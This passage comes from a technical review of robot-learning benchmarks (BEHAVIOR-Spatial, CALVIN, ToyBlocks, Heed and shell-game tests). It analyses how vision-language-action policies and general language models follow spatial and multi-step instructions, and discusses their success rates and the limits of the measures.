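Yang and colleagues keep an image from a demonstration and change its instruction to a new combination, such as putting the blue cube on the green plate. No recording shows the right movement for that image, so they find another demonstration in which the arm does the step the new instruction requires, here placing something on the green plate. They combine the network's internal signal for the changed instruction with its signal for the images in that other demonstration, and train it to produce the movement recorded there. On the real arm, success on the new combinations rose from 9 to 43 of 60 rollouts, with no loss on the familiar ones. In simulation, the success rates of three VLAs rose from 1–8% to 64–84% on two-step tasks and reached 32–63% on three-step ones. The method needs a fixed order of steps and a demonstration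 of each step. Its tests use colours, so they don't show whether it would help with "upside-down" or "third from the left".

Another approach is to have a general language model handle the spatial part of the task. Hickok built a simulated copy of an SO-101 set-up and tested nine robot models on instructions such as "Place the flower pot next to the bottle opener". The best scored about 61 out of 100. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general language model, scored 83.2 by writing code to find the objects and move the arm, and using one of the robot models, Galaxea 0.5, for the grasp. On the physical arm, the combination succeeded in 29 of 45 rollouts and Galaxea 0.5 alone in 24, a difference that could be chance. The difference was clearer on "next to" placements, where the combination succeeded in 8 of 9 and Galaxea 0.5 alone in 2 of 9. None of the combination's 16 failures involved the wrong object, but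 the instructions name every object, so they test placement more than the kind of object choice that Spa-Bench's policies got wrong. The combination was also slower, with a median of 197 seconds per rollout on the physical arm against 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

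## BEHAVIOR-Spatial: answering, pointing and acting compared

Spa-Bench showed that a policy can fail on a spatial instruction but succeed in the same scene when the instruction names the target. It did not show whether the VLM inside the policy could have worked out the target. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) compares the answers a VLM gives about a scene, the places it points to, and the movements of a robot model built on it. The scenes come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated household activities.

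The benchmark has 3,256 four-choice questions, such as which object is closest to the robot's arm. Some come with one image and others with several, taken as the robot turns or drives through a building. In 1,240 pointing queries, the model receives an instruction and the image from the robot's head camera, and must give the coordinates of one point on the target. The 24 robot tasks use a simulated robot with two arms and a mobile base. In 14 of them it reaches for an object or puts one down, and in the other 10 it drives to a place. The pointing queries and just over half of the questions use the same objects and relations as the robot tasks, so a tester can compare answering, pointing and acting on one task.

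Each instruction depends on direction, distance or size. Examples include "the dice closest to the board game on the bed" and the second-leftmost tool on a countertop. For questions about a single image, left and right are defined from the camera's viewpoint. The prompt also states that an object further from the camera is "in front of" a nearer one. Most English speakers would say the opposite, so a model that overlooked this rule would lose marks for using the phrase in its ordinary sense.

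The baseline policy uses the π0.5 design but replaces the original VLM with the open Qwen3.5-4B. Chen and colleagues froze the VLM so that robot training could not damage it, and trained a new action head on the demonstrations.

### Strict success, soft success and wrong targets

A rollout is a strict success if the robot completes the interaction. In a reaching task, the hand must touch the object specified in the instruction. To put a knife to the right of a cutting board, for example, the robot must release the knife on the countertop, on the correct side and at least 17 centimetres from the board's centre. Touching another candidate object, or putting the knife on the wrong side, is a wrong-target error.

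Many rollouts run out of time before reaching either outcome. Soft success includes some of these as well as the strict successes. An unfinished reach counts as a soft success if the hand came closer to the right object than it ever got to any other candidate. An unfinished placement counts if, for example, the robot is still holding the knife but has it on the correct side.

Soft success can overstate how often the robot was heading for the right object. A hand that hovers near two boxes will be closer to the right one about half the time by chance. On new scenes, the baseline left about a third of its rollouts unfinished, and about 40% of those earned soft credit. Chance could account for a good part of that, since the reaching tasks have between two and seven candidates on average. The wrong-target rate is stronger evidence because it counts only completed touches and placements.

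### A familiar scene and a different request

Chen and colleagues tested manipulation in two ways. The 469 held-out rollouts used new arrangements of objects and reversed the spatial relation the policy had practised, for instance from "closest" to "farthest". The 700 "prompt probe" rollouts kept an arrangement from training, but the instruction called for a different object.

BEHAVIOR-Spatial also tests several changes to the baseline. One uses LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters inside the VLM. Another starts from an action head already trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. The last three give the policy an extra image that marks the correct target.

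| Policy | Held-out: soft | Held-out: strict | Probe: soft | Probe: strict | Probe: wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.6% | 27.9% | 16.1% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| LoRA training of the VLM | 43.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% | 9.6% | 68.1% |
| Start from DROID | 40.1% | 24.7% | 16.6% | 8.9% | 66.0% |
| Target marked with a dot | 60.3% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 24.9% | 43.9% |
| Dot, plus the first image of the rollout | 59.1% | 41.8% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 42.4% |
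| Target marked on a heat map | 59.3% | 39.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 46.0% |

The baseline did much worse in familiar scenes than in new ones, which makes sense if it had memorised where to go. In one failed rollout, the instruction's target was the largest food item, an oatmeal box, but the arm went to a bag of chips, the target of the original training instruction for that scene.

The storage-box task shows how strongly a learned movement can pull a robot toward the wrong object. A robot that ignored the instruction and chose at random between the two candidate boxes would be right about half the time. On the probe, the baseline succeeded in 2 of 50 rollouts, even by the soft measure, compared with 68.8% soft success on the same task in held-out scenes. As in RoboFollow's spatial tests, the hardest cases are those in which a learned movement leads to the wrong object.

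The robot's starting position can also reveal the target. In one task, the correct paperback was linked to a fixed side in the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues added movement to the start of each demonstration so that the robot began midway between the two candidate books. On 69 probe rollouts, wrong-target errors fell from 79.7% to 43.5% and soft success rose from 11.6% to 36.2%. However, the robot touched the right book no more often, and strict success stayed at 10.1%, or 7 rollouts. The added movement also gave the policy more data, so the side bias may not explain the whole change.

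### A red dot on the target

In the dot experiment, the simulator calculates the centre of the correct object or destination, and a program marks it with a small red dot on a copy of the head-camera image. The policy receives this marked image along with its usual camera views in both training and testing, so it no longer needs to identify what "second leftmost" refers to.

The dot raised soft success from 41.6% to 60.3% on held-out scenes and from 16.1% to 38.0% on the probe. Since the movements and scenes are the same with and without the dot, the gain measures how much the policy loses by failing to find the target itself. Some of the remaining failures are in execution. In the knife task on held-out scenes, the dot raised soft success from 70.8% to 100%, so the robot had the knife on the correct side in all 24 rollouts, but it finished the placement in only 8.

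Besides execution, choosing the target remains a problem. On the probe, 43.9% of rollouts ended at the wrong target even though the dot marked the correct one. In training, the dot always sat on the object that the demonstration went to, so the policy could find its target from either the dot or the familiar layout. Nothing in training taught it which to follow when they indicated different objects, so the gain from the dot probably understates how much choosing the target matters.

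The results also vary a lot by task. On the probe, the dot raised strict success at reaching for a soda can from 12% to 62%, but strict success at putting a bowl on the right level of a cabinet fell from 8% to 4%.

Because a robot in a real kitchen has no simulator to draw the dot, Chen and colleagues had a VLM guess where it should go and gave the guess to the same policy. With guesses from Qwen3.5-4B, soft success on held-out scenes was 48.8%, which is 39% of the gain from perfect dots. In the separate pointing queries, this VLM put its point on the target only 38.6% of the time, or 46.6% with small misses allowed. The policy therefore did better with unreliable dots than with none. Two other VLMs gave nearly the same result.

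The dot helped more than additional demonstrations did. A policy given the dot and trained on only 30% of the demonstrations reached 56.1% soft success on held-out scenes, well above the baseline trained on all of them.

### Whether seeing predicts acting

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, correctly answered 82.1% of the general questions about a single image, where guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 scored 77.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.5%. On direction alone, which earlier VLMs did poorly on in 2025 tests, Astra scored 85.8%. The best open model, Molmo2-8B, scored 51.8%, and Qwen3.5-4B, the baseline policy's VLM, scored 46.8%. Developers who need an open VLM for their robot model therefore start from a much weaker one.

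The VLM taken out of π0.5 scored 0.9%. Chen and colleagues count a reply as wrong if their program can't match it to one of the four options. Random guessing among the options would score about 25%, so most of π0.5's replies were probably unusable. The score shows that the network can no longer answer in the required format, but it is weak evidence of what the network perceives. The VLM from OpenHelix, another VLA, scored 9.6%, and the same caution applies.

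Answering questions well does not guarantee pointing well. The smaller Molmo2-4B scored 53.0% on questions about the robot tasks, and the larger Molmo2-8B scored 50.0%. On the pointing queries for those tasks, Molmo2-4B scored 26.8% and Molmo2-8B scored 44.6%.

*MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in some models. Its 4,500 questions about photographs combine up to three conditions, as in a request for the round cup on the speaker's right that is furthest away. A model must choose the right answer and draw a box around the object. The box counts if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. On questions with three conditions, GPT-5.2-Thinking chose the right answer 45.8% of the time, but it both chose the right answer and drew an acceptable box only 9.4% of the time.

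Across all questions, GPT-5.2-Thinking's score fell from 57.9% to 11.5%, while that of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, also in its reasoning mode, fell only from 46.8% to 37.4%. A loose box fails this test even if its centre is on the right object, so some of the gap may reflect how much each model was trained to draw boxes. All 37 models tested predate GPT-6.

To test whether such scores predict what a robot does, Chen and colleagues ranked their 14 manipulation tasks by how well Qwen3.5-4B answered or pointed, and again by how often each policy succeeded. They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

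| Policy (soft success, held-out scenes) | Correlation with answering | Correlation with pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LoRA training of the VLM | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Dot | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Dot, plus the first image | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Heat map | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Pointing predicts action better than answering does for the dot and heat-map policies, two of the best, but answering is the better predictor for the baseline. With only 14 tasks, a correlation of 0.70 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, so none of these differences is reliable.

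There is also reason to doubt that good pointing causes the success, because the dot and heat-map policies receive the correct target from the simulator and so rely little on the VLM's own ability to point. A simpler explanation is that some tasks have small objects or many candidates, which makes both pointing and reaching hard.

In the driving tasks, how well the model answered questions about a destination's location had little relation to how often the robot reached it. Qwen3.5-4B answered between 16.7% and 40.0% of the questions about each destination correctly, and the robot reached its destination in 22.5% to 92.5% of rollouts. Familiarity with the route seems to matter more. In one check in a two-floor house, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 rollouts that began in an area covered in its training and in none of 20 that began elsewhere in the kitchen.

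### Training the VLM to point

If a supplied dot helps, a VLA might also benefit from learning to locate targets itself. In *ST4VLA*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train a VLM to mark points, boxes and paths in web and robot images. They then train it together with an action head on demonstrations, while continuing to train it to locate objects. In this second stage, they add a prompt to each instruction that tells the model to locate the key object. They also halve the gradients passed from the action head back to the VLM, to protect what the VLM has learned.

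They tested the parts of this method on two simulated robots in SimplerEnv and on a set of photographs in which a model has to find the object a phrase describes.

| Training | Google Robot | WidowX | Finding the described object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 66.1% | 54.7% | Near chance after 20,000 steps |
| Mixed with pointing data | 70.2% | 61.1% | 47.1% |
| Mixed, with the added prompt | 78.8% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
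| The same, after training on pointing first | 84.6% | 73.2% | 71.2% |

Training on robot demonstrations alone destroyed most of the VLM's ability to locate objects, and models that kept this ability also controlled the arm better. Ye and colleagues compared the corrections that each kind of training makes to the network. These were poorly aligned under simple mixing, with a similarity of 0.25, and the added prompt raised this to 0.42.

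These tasks are a weak test of spatial language because few of them require choosing between similar objects by position. They include picking up a Coke can, opening a drawer and putting a carrot on a plate. The method raised the score for moving one object near another from 69.8% to 98.0%, but when the colours and textures changed, it lowered the score on the same task from 80.3% to 74.5%. A probe like the one in BEHAVIOR-Spatial, with a familiar scene and a new target, would show whether the gains come from following the instruction.

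Lee and colleagues also trained a small VLM on 6,791 of their own questions, rewarding it for correct answers and accurate boxes. They report that a VLA built on it did better on two simulated robot benchmarks, including LIBERO.

### General-purpose models that write the robot's program

Chen and colleagues also tried general models not trained on the demonstrations. A language model writes a Python program for each task, using ready-made commands such as "drive up to this point" and "move the hand here". It can revise the program over ten practice rollouts, using feedback from each on whether the robot succeeded and whether the hand ended nearer the right object. The program then runs unchanged on the same held-out scenes as the VLAs.

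| Controller | Soft success | Strict success | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 66.1% | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 61.2% | 47.3% | 23.0% |
| Program by Gemini 3 | 50.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| Program by Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0% | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| Program by Qwen3.5-4B | 37.1% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Baseline VLA | 41.6% | 27.9% | 38.2% |

The programs by Fable 5.1 and Astra had higher strict success than the VLA that received the correct target as a dot, which reached 44.8%. When robots running these programs touched or placed something, they chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with 42% for the baseline VLA.

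The two Qwen programs show the weakness of soft success. They score almost as high on it as the baseline VLA but complete about one task in 20. Most of their rollouts ended before the robot had touched or placed anything.

The remaining wrong targets may be weak evidence of how well Astra or Fable 5.1 can see, because a running program relies on other models for perception. It uses Molmo2-8B to point at objects and GPT-5 to answer questions about the images. GPT-5 scored only 61.7% on single-image direction questions, compared with Astra's 85.8%.

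Two features of the test favor the programs. The simulator stops while a program computes or waits for another model, so slow programs aren't penalized. The ready-made commands also handle much of the control. The Decoder describes an earlier study of seven manipulation tasks in which even the strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, failed most of the tasks without such high-level commands. Chen and colleagues ran the programs only on held-out scenes, so there is no direct comparison on the probe.

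### Newer models and direct control

In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a more difficult robot, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

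Astra had perfect scores on playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. This suggests that the models were better at working out what to do than at handling awkward objects. However, most of these tasks have an obvious target, so a high score does not show that a model can work out which object a phrase such as "second from the left" refers to.

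A general model can also control the robot directly, by looking at camera images during the task and choosing each movement. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compares this with having the model write a control program, using a physical robot with two arms. Toropov's company, Toloka, sells datasets and other services to AI developers, so this is a vendor's own test. In the harder of two set-ups, the robot had to pick one of three objects by name and put it in the correct one of two containers. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes when it controlled the robot directly, while a program it had written succeeded in 30%.

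The program was good at identifying the right object. Most of its errors came from cases the code didn't handle, such as clamps and other unusually shaped objects. A third method, in which Astra chose from a list of predefined movements described in words, succeeded in only 25% of scenes in the easier set-up, with one object and one container. Even with only 20 scenes, the gap between 90% and 30% is too large to put down to chance. But the test compared only ways of using general models, so it doesn't show how a fine-tuned VLA would have done in the same scenes.

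Direct control was still slow enough that Toropov had to adjust the set-up to allow for the delay, and each attempt cost about $5. Speed matters most when the robot can't pause. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands per second, it lasted only five seconds because it could not compute fast enough. Precision was also a limit in the same report, where Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

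Harder tasks cost much more. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot controllers by their results on many benchmarks, and general language models now hold the top two places. Playground, which sells evaluations, estimates that the top-ranked model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. These figures appear to include failed attempts, so a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $12.

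Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the top model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster projection extends a three-month trend over a year, and much of that trend comes from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days.

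## CALVIN and ToyBlocks: several instructions in a row

Each robot task in BEHAVIOR-Spatial ends after one reach, one placement or one drive. Household requests often have several steps, and a robot that can do each step separately may still fail to do them in sequence. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests this by giving a simulated arm five instructions in a row, for example to open a drawer, push a block into it, take the block out, stack it on another and close the drawer. The score depends on how many steps the arm completes before its first failure.

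### How CALVIN tests a chain

The arm stands at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three coloured blocks. The desk comes in four versions, A to D, which have different textures and have the door, drawer, switch and button in different places. Researchers can test a policy on D after training it on D alone, on all four versions, or on only A, B and C, so that D is new to it.

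To collect CALVIN's training data, three untrained people steered the arm through a virtual-reality headset for about 24 hours in total. Unlike in ordinary demonstrations, the researchers gave them no set tasks and asked them only to explore without dropping anything off the table. A program then compared the simulator's state at the start and end of short stretches of the recordings. If a block had slid more than 10 centimetres to the left, for instance, the program labelled that stretch with a matching sentence from more than 400 that crowd workers had written. Only 1% of the data received a label.

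The benchmark scores the test with the same kind of check. When the simulator detects that the arm has completed a task, the policy receives the next instruction. If the arm doesn't complete a task, the chain ends. Mees and colleagues chose a fixed set of 1,000 chains drawn from 34 tasks, leaving out impossible sequences and ones that undo their own steps. The test instructions use new wording, but all 34 tasks occur in training. Researchers usually report the average length, which *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) defines as the mean number of tasks completed per chain of five.

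### The first scores

The first policy tested on CALVIN learned from the play recordings how to get from one moment to a later one. Its goal was usually an image of the later moment, but for labelled stretches it could also be a sentence. The table shows its results when it trained and tested on environment D. The last column shows the expected score if each step succeeded independently at the same rate as the first.

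| Steps completed in a row | Measured | If steps were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 23.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 2.8% |

The average length works out to 0.65. After completing the first step, the policy completed the second only about a quarter of the time, roughly half its rate on the first. Some later steps may be harder tasks, since a chain can't begin with "put the grasped object in the slider". But the arm also starts the second step wherever the first one left it, and Mees and colleagues observed that success depended heavily on the arm's starting position.

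A second comparison supports this. In a test of single tasks, each rollout began from the first frame of an unseen recording, where the arm might already be next to the drawer it had to open. One version of the policy, which also had a touch sensor, succeeded in 54.2% of those rollouts, but it completed the first step of a chain 28.5% of the time when it started from a neutral position, which gives no hint of the task. The two tests contain different mixes of tasks, so the arm's position may not explain the whole difference. Mees and colleagues also saw the policy handle a block correctly but confuse red with blue.

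Training the policy on more data, from all four desks, reduced its success on the first step from 48.9% to 28.2%. When the policy had not been trained on desk D, it completed the first step in 20.2% of chains and two steps in 0.2%.

Later models have surpassed these scores. By 2025 the strongest averaged more than four completed tasks per chain, even on a test desk not seen in training. CALVIN is still in use, and *Chain of World* (2026) follows the original protocol of 1,000 chains of five tasks.

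### Five steps at 90%

Suppose a policy completes each step with probability p, whatever happened before. It completes at least two steps with probability p², at least three with probability p³, and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected length of a chain:

E = p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

With p = 0.9, this is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 = 3.69. The policy completes all five steps in 59% of chains, so an average length of 3.69 out of 5 can make it seem better at finishing chains than it is. An average of 4 corresponds to about 93% success per step and 68% of chains finished. To finish 90% of chains, the policy needs about 98% success per step.

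Real steps depend on one another, which can lower or raise the score. The score falls when one step disturbs an object that a later step needs. For example, if the arm nudges the blue block against the wall of the desk while opening the drawer, the drawer step still counts as a success because the simulator checks only how far the drawer moved. The failure appears two steps later, when the arm can't grip the block, and a tester who sorts failures by step will blame the grasp.

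An arm whose grasp succeeds 70% of the time would complete five steps in a row 17% of the time without retries. If it has time for a second try at each step, and a miss leaves the block where it was, each step succeeds 91% of the time and five in a row succeed 62% of the time. If a miss usually knocks the block into an awkward position, so that the second try works only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 82% and 37%. A small difference in how the arm misses can therefore affect success over a chain more than a few points of grasping accuracy.

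Failures can also cluster in particular scenes. A policy that completed all five steps in 74% of chains and none in the rest, perhaps because it always failed on a certain layout, would also average about 3.69 steps. It would be much more useful than a policy whose steps succeed or fail independently, but the two would have about the same average length.

### What a CALVIN chain leaves out

CALVIN makes sequences easier to follow in one important respect, because the simulator detects when each step is finished and replaces the instruction. A robot told to "put the block under the cup, then move the mug" has to notice for itself that the first half is done, as it does with RoboFollow's "first A then B" instructions. A policy without memory can do well in CALVIN because the current instruction always describes the current step. Two later benchmarks, RoboMME and LIBERO-Mem, have tasks that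 require memory of past steps.

Hidden objects cause little trouble either, because an instruction to fetch a block from the drawer or cabinet gives its location. Spatial words mostly give the direction of a movement, as in sliding a block or a door to the left, while colour identifies the block. The desk, robot and fixed camera keep the same positions in all four versions, so "left" is always the same direction in the image. A high score on CALVIN is good evidence that a policy can move from one familiar task to another, but weak evidence that it understands which object "the block to the left of the mug" refers to.

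### ToyBlocks: demonstrations from a planner

CALVIN's researchers could not control the order of events in the play data. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, released ToyBlocks, a simulated arm and table of blocks that lets researchers choose what the training data contain. The aim, according to Ai2's *ToyBlocks*, is to trace why a robot fails by changing the training data or the model and repeating a test. The blocks have letters and pictures on their faces, so a robot may have to turn a block over to tell where it belongs. One task is to build a tower that spells "Ai2".

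The system makes its demonstrations without a human operator. It first learns short behaviours, such as pushing a block or flipping it onto another face, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). These behaviours can use the blocks' exact positions, which the simulator supplies. A planner then chooses an order of behaviours that leads to the goal and computes the arm's path between them. In an example from Park's *ToyBlocks* (2026), a Korean guide to the software, the arm has to flip a block that has another block beside it, so the planner adds a step to clear the space first. The simulator checks the result of each step and of the whole task. A single graphics card can run the process up to 24 times faster than real time, not counting image rendering.

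The first release contains demonstrations of building three-block towers in scenes with 4 to 10 blocks. According to Park, Ai2's announcement gives the number of demonstrations as 85,336, while its data page gives 83,496. By the data page's figures, the demonstrations total about 1,600 hours, and the typical plan has five short behaviours, with a maximum of 18.

Ai2 kept only successful demonstrations and cut out failed attempts that the arm then repeated. The data therefore contain fewer difficult starting scenes than the planner faced. They also contain no recoveries, so a policy trained on them gets no examples of what to do after dropping a block. CALVIN's play data are messier but include recoveries. In a chain where a second try can make the difference between 17% and 62%, the lack of recoveries could hurt a policy more than the cleaner data help it.

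### Unfamiliar orders and unfamiliar places

O'Shei (2026), in *ToyBlocks brings controlled baselines to robot learning*, lists three abilities that the framework should help to separate: spatial reasoning, putting familiar actions in an unfamiliar order, and handling objects in positions outside the training range. WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026), a Dutch news report, reports that Ai2 tested three robot models, ManiFlow, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. In one test, the models trained with blocks on the left side of the table and then had to work on the right side. In another, they trained on towers of two and five blocks and then had to build towers of three and four.

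The models did poorly on both, although all three were pretrained on large amounts of data. Ai2 improved the results but considers the problem far from solved.

Working on the right side of the table requires arm movements that the training data do not contain, so a failure could come from control as well as perception. In RoboFollow, by contrast, every movement in the tests also appears in the demonstrations.

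The tower test is closer to a test of sequence. A model trained on towers of two and five encounters three-block towers only as a stage in building five, so every demonstration goes on to add a fourth block. To stop at three, the model has to follow the goal it was given instead of the learned pattern of adding another block. Spa-Bench's policies may have had a similar problem with counting.

### Testing the planner and the arm separately

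ToyBlocks lets a researcher supply a correct plan and test only the movements, or pair a planning model with one that carries out the movements. WATTBA reports the following success rates.

| Test | Who chooses the steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, simulated arm | The tester | 80% |
| Single actions, physical arm | The tester | 81% |
| Three-block tasks, simulated arm | A supplied plan | 54–59% |
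| Spelling a word, simulated arm | Molmo 2, a VLM | 55.5% |
| Spelling a word, physical arm | Molmo 2, a VLM | 50% (15 of 30) |

The models in the physical tests were trained only in simulation, so the close results of 80% and 81% are a good sign that the simulated blocks behave like real ones. The spelling tests used the easiest version, with every letter upright and visible.

A three-letter tower needs at least two pick-ups and two placements. If each action independently succeeded 80% of the time, the arm would finish 41% of towers, below the 55.5% in simulation. Retries may explain part of the gap, since Molmo 2 chooses each action anew and can repeat one that failed. The single-action tests also include flips, which are probably harder and which the easy spelling tasks don't need. The physical arm made 30 attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

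The robot did about as well with Molmo 2 as the planner as it did with a supplied plan, which suggests that movement was the main limit. That holds only for tasks where the plan is easy to find. If the letters start face down, the planner has to search for them, and the result could differ.

Ai2 also had a general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, direct the arm. The model received camera images and issued commands stating what the arm should pick up. It solved all 30 ordinary stacking puzzles. In a harder test, it had to search up to eight blocks for the letters of a three-letter word and spell it. Half of the layouts were missing one letter, so the right response was to report that the task was impossible. Opus 5.5 got 63% right on this test with action descriptions it had written itself, 36% with descriptions by a human expert and 24% with the standard ones.

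If the 63% covers both kinds of layout, a model that always declared the task impossible would have scored 50%. The scores of 24% and 36% are below that, so with those descriptions the model must often have failed on layouts with a missing letter as well. Changing how the actions were described moved the same planning model's score by up to 39 points. When a general model directs a robot, a low score may therefore reflect the interface as much as the model.

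### A new instruction partway through

In CALVIN the instruction changes only after a step succeeds, but people also change their minds partway through a step. *Heed* (Yardımcı, 2026) tests whether a VLA follows an instruction that replaces another during a rollout, using LIBERO's Goal suite and a copy of GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned on it.

Yardımcı chose 12 pairs of tasks. The robot began the first task, and the instruction changed to the second after 40% or 70% of the time the first normally takes. In control rollouts without a switch, the robot had never finished the first task by either point, so it still had the chance to change course. Yardımcı ran 1,080 rollouts for each switch time.

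| When the instruction changed | Finished neither | Finished just the first | Finished both | Finished just the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 40% of the normal time | 479 | 541 | 20 | 40 |
| At 70% of the normal time | 258 | 786 | 24 | 12 |

The robot completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 rollouts, or 4.4%, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. The same copy of GR00T succeeded in 81 or 82 of 100 rollouts on the suite when it had the instruction from the start. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GR00T also usually did a different task when the instruction was changed before the rollout began. The instruction determines the task at the start of a rollout but has much less influence after that.

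That influence fades early. A further run tested six switch times, with 360 rollouts at each. The robot did only the new task in 123 rollouts when the switch came at 10% of the normal time, in 15 at 25%, and in none at 85%.

LangForce's upper limit on what a policy can learn from an instruction may explain this, because the limit shrinks during a rollout. At the start, the scene allows ten tasks, but once the arm is over the stove, the image shows which one it is doing. Every demonstration has a single instruction, so from that point a policy can predict the recorded movements without the words, and imitation doesn't train it to keep using them. Yardımcı cites an analysis that reaches the same conclusion.

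The new instruction evidently disrupts what the arm is doing without redirecting it to the new task. π0.5 solved 89% of rollouts on these tasks when the instruction stayed fixed. After a switch, it completed the new task in only 18 of 2,160 rollouts, did only the old task in 29%, and did neither in 70%. An arm that stalls halfway may be safer for a person nearby than one that carries on with the old task.

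The arm also has to start the new task from an unusual position. LIBERO's demonstrations begin with the arm at rest, so they don't show how to get from the stove to the wine bottle. CALVIN's play data contain many such transitions, which may be one reason models can move between its tasks.

### Rewarding the current instruction

One remedy is to add the missing transitions to the training data. In a method called Wormhole, as Yardımcı describes it, a scripted program moves the arm from the middle of one task towards the goal of another, then returns control to the policy. Training π0.5 on recordings of these transitions raised its success rate after a late switch from about 1% to between 85% and 92%. The model could therefore learn to change course, but someone has to write the program that generates the recordings.

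Yardımcı proposes to use reinforcement learning instead, which needs only a way to check the outcome. The reward is

r = r_task + 0.5 × r_obey

The first term is 1 if the last instruction is fulfilled when the rollout ends. The second term is 1 at the moment the robot fulfils its current instruction, and it counts once per instruction. If the instruction changes, the robot scores 1.5 for finishing the new task and nothing if it finishes only the old one. When a request is given as two successive instructions, fulfilling the first also adds 0.5, which resembles the partial credit in a CALVIN chain.

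After a simple switch, both terms reward the same goal, so the second term changes the size of the reward but not the rewarded behaviour. The policy should learn mostly from instruction switches during training, because the image then no longer shows which goal is rewarded. The planned switches include a different task, a prohibition ("do not ..."), a two-step sequence and a correction such as "stop, put it back". This variety is meant to keep the policy from learning to look only for an object's name.

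Yardımcı has not yet trained a policy this way. The planned experiment compares this training with the same reinforcement learning under fixed instructions, and checks that performance on ordinary tasks doesn't get worse. Progress may be slow at first, because reinforcement learning needs successes to build on and GR00T rarely followed a switch at 40% or 70%. Starting with earlier switches would produce more successes.

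In the other half of the proposal, the VLM writes notes about what the robot has done. These notes would reach the action head through the same input as the instruction, so they can help only if the policy responds to changes in that text.

On a physical robot, no simulator reports whether the task is done, so the reward also requires a way to judge success. Yardımcı tested a VLM as the judge by showing it two camera images from the last step of each of 200 rollouts, half of them successful, and asking whether the robot had completed the task. When a successful rollout was paired with a failed one, the VLM gave the successful one a higher probability of "yes" 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

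## Shell games: finding an object that is out of sight

In CALVIN, an instruction to fetch a block from the drawer states where the block is, but the instruction in a shell game doesn't give the object's location. Someone puts a ball under one of three identical cups, and the robot later has to pick the cup with the ball. By then, the camera image shows the same three cups whichever one the ball is under.

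A memoryless policy's chance of picking each cup is therefore the same in every case. Call those chances q₁, q₂ and q₃. If the ball is equally likely to be under each cup, then

success = ⅓q₁ + ⅓q₂ + ⅓q₃ = ⅓(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≤ ⅓

A policy that always takes the left-hand cup or chooses at random succeeds at most one time in three, and failed grasps lower the score further. This limit holds only if the object ends up under each of the three cups equally often.

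### Remembering a place, or following a cup

The name "shell game" covers two tests. In one, the cups stay put after the ball is hidden, so the robot only has to remember which cup hides it. In the other, someone swaps the cups, and the robot also has to track the one with the ball.

Suppose a person swaps two of the three cups at random. If the ball is under cup A, swapping A with B moves it to B's place, swapping A with C moves it to C's place, and swapping B with C leaves it where it was. Each swap has a probability of one third, so a robot that remembers the starting place but misses the swap does no better than one that guesses at random. If a benchmark mixes games with and without swaps, a model that cannot track the ball at all can still get a good average by remembering where it started.

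### VLMs lose the ball after one swap

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) examined the cup games in the Perception Test, an older video benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set, but in some clips the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the ball from a single frame. On the 107 questions left after removing these clips, the score fell to 36.45%. Liu and Lee then dropped the clips without a swap and kept only those with three cups. On the remaining 65 videos, Gemini 3 Pro answered 20 correctly (30.77%), slightly fewer than the roughly 22 expected from guessing.

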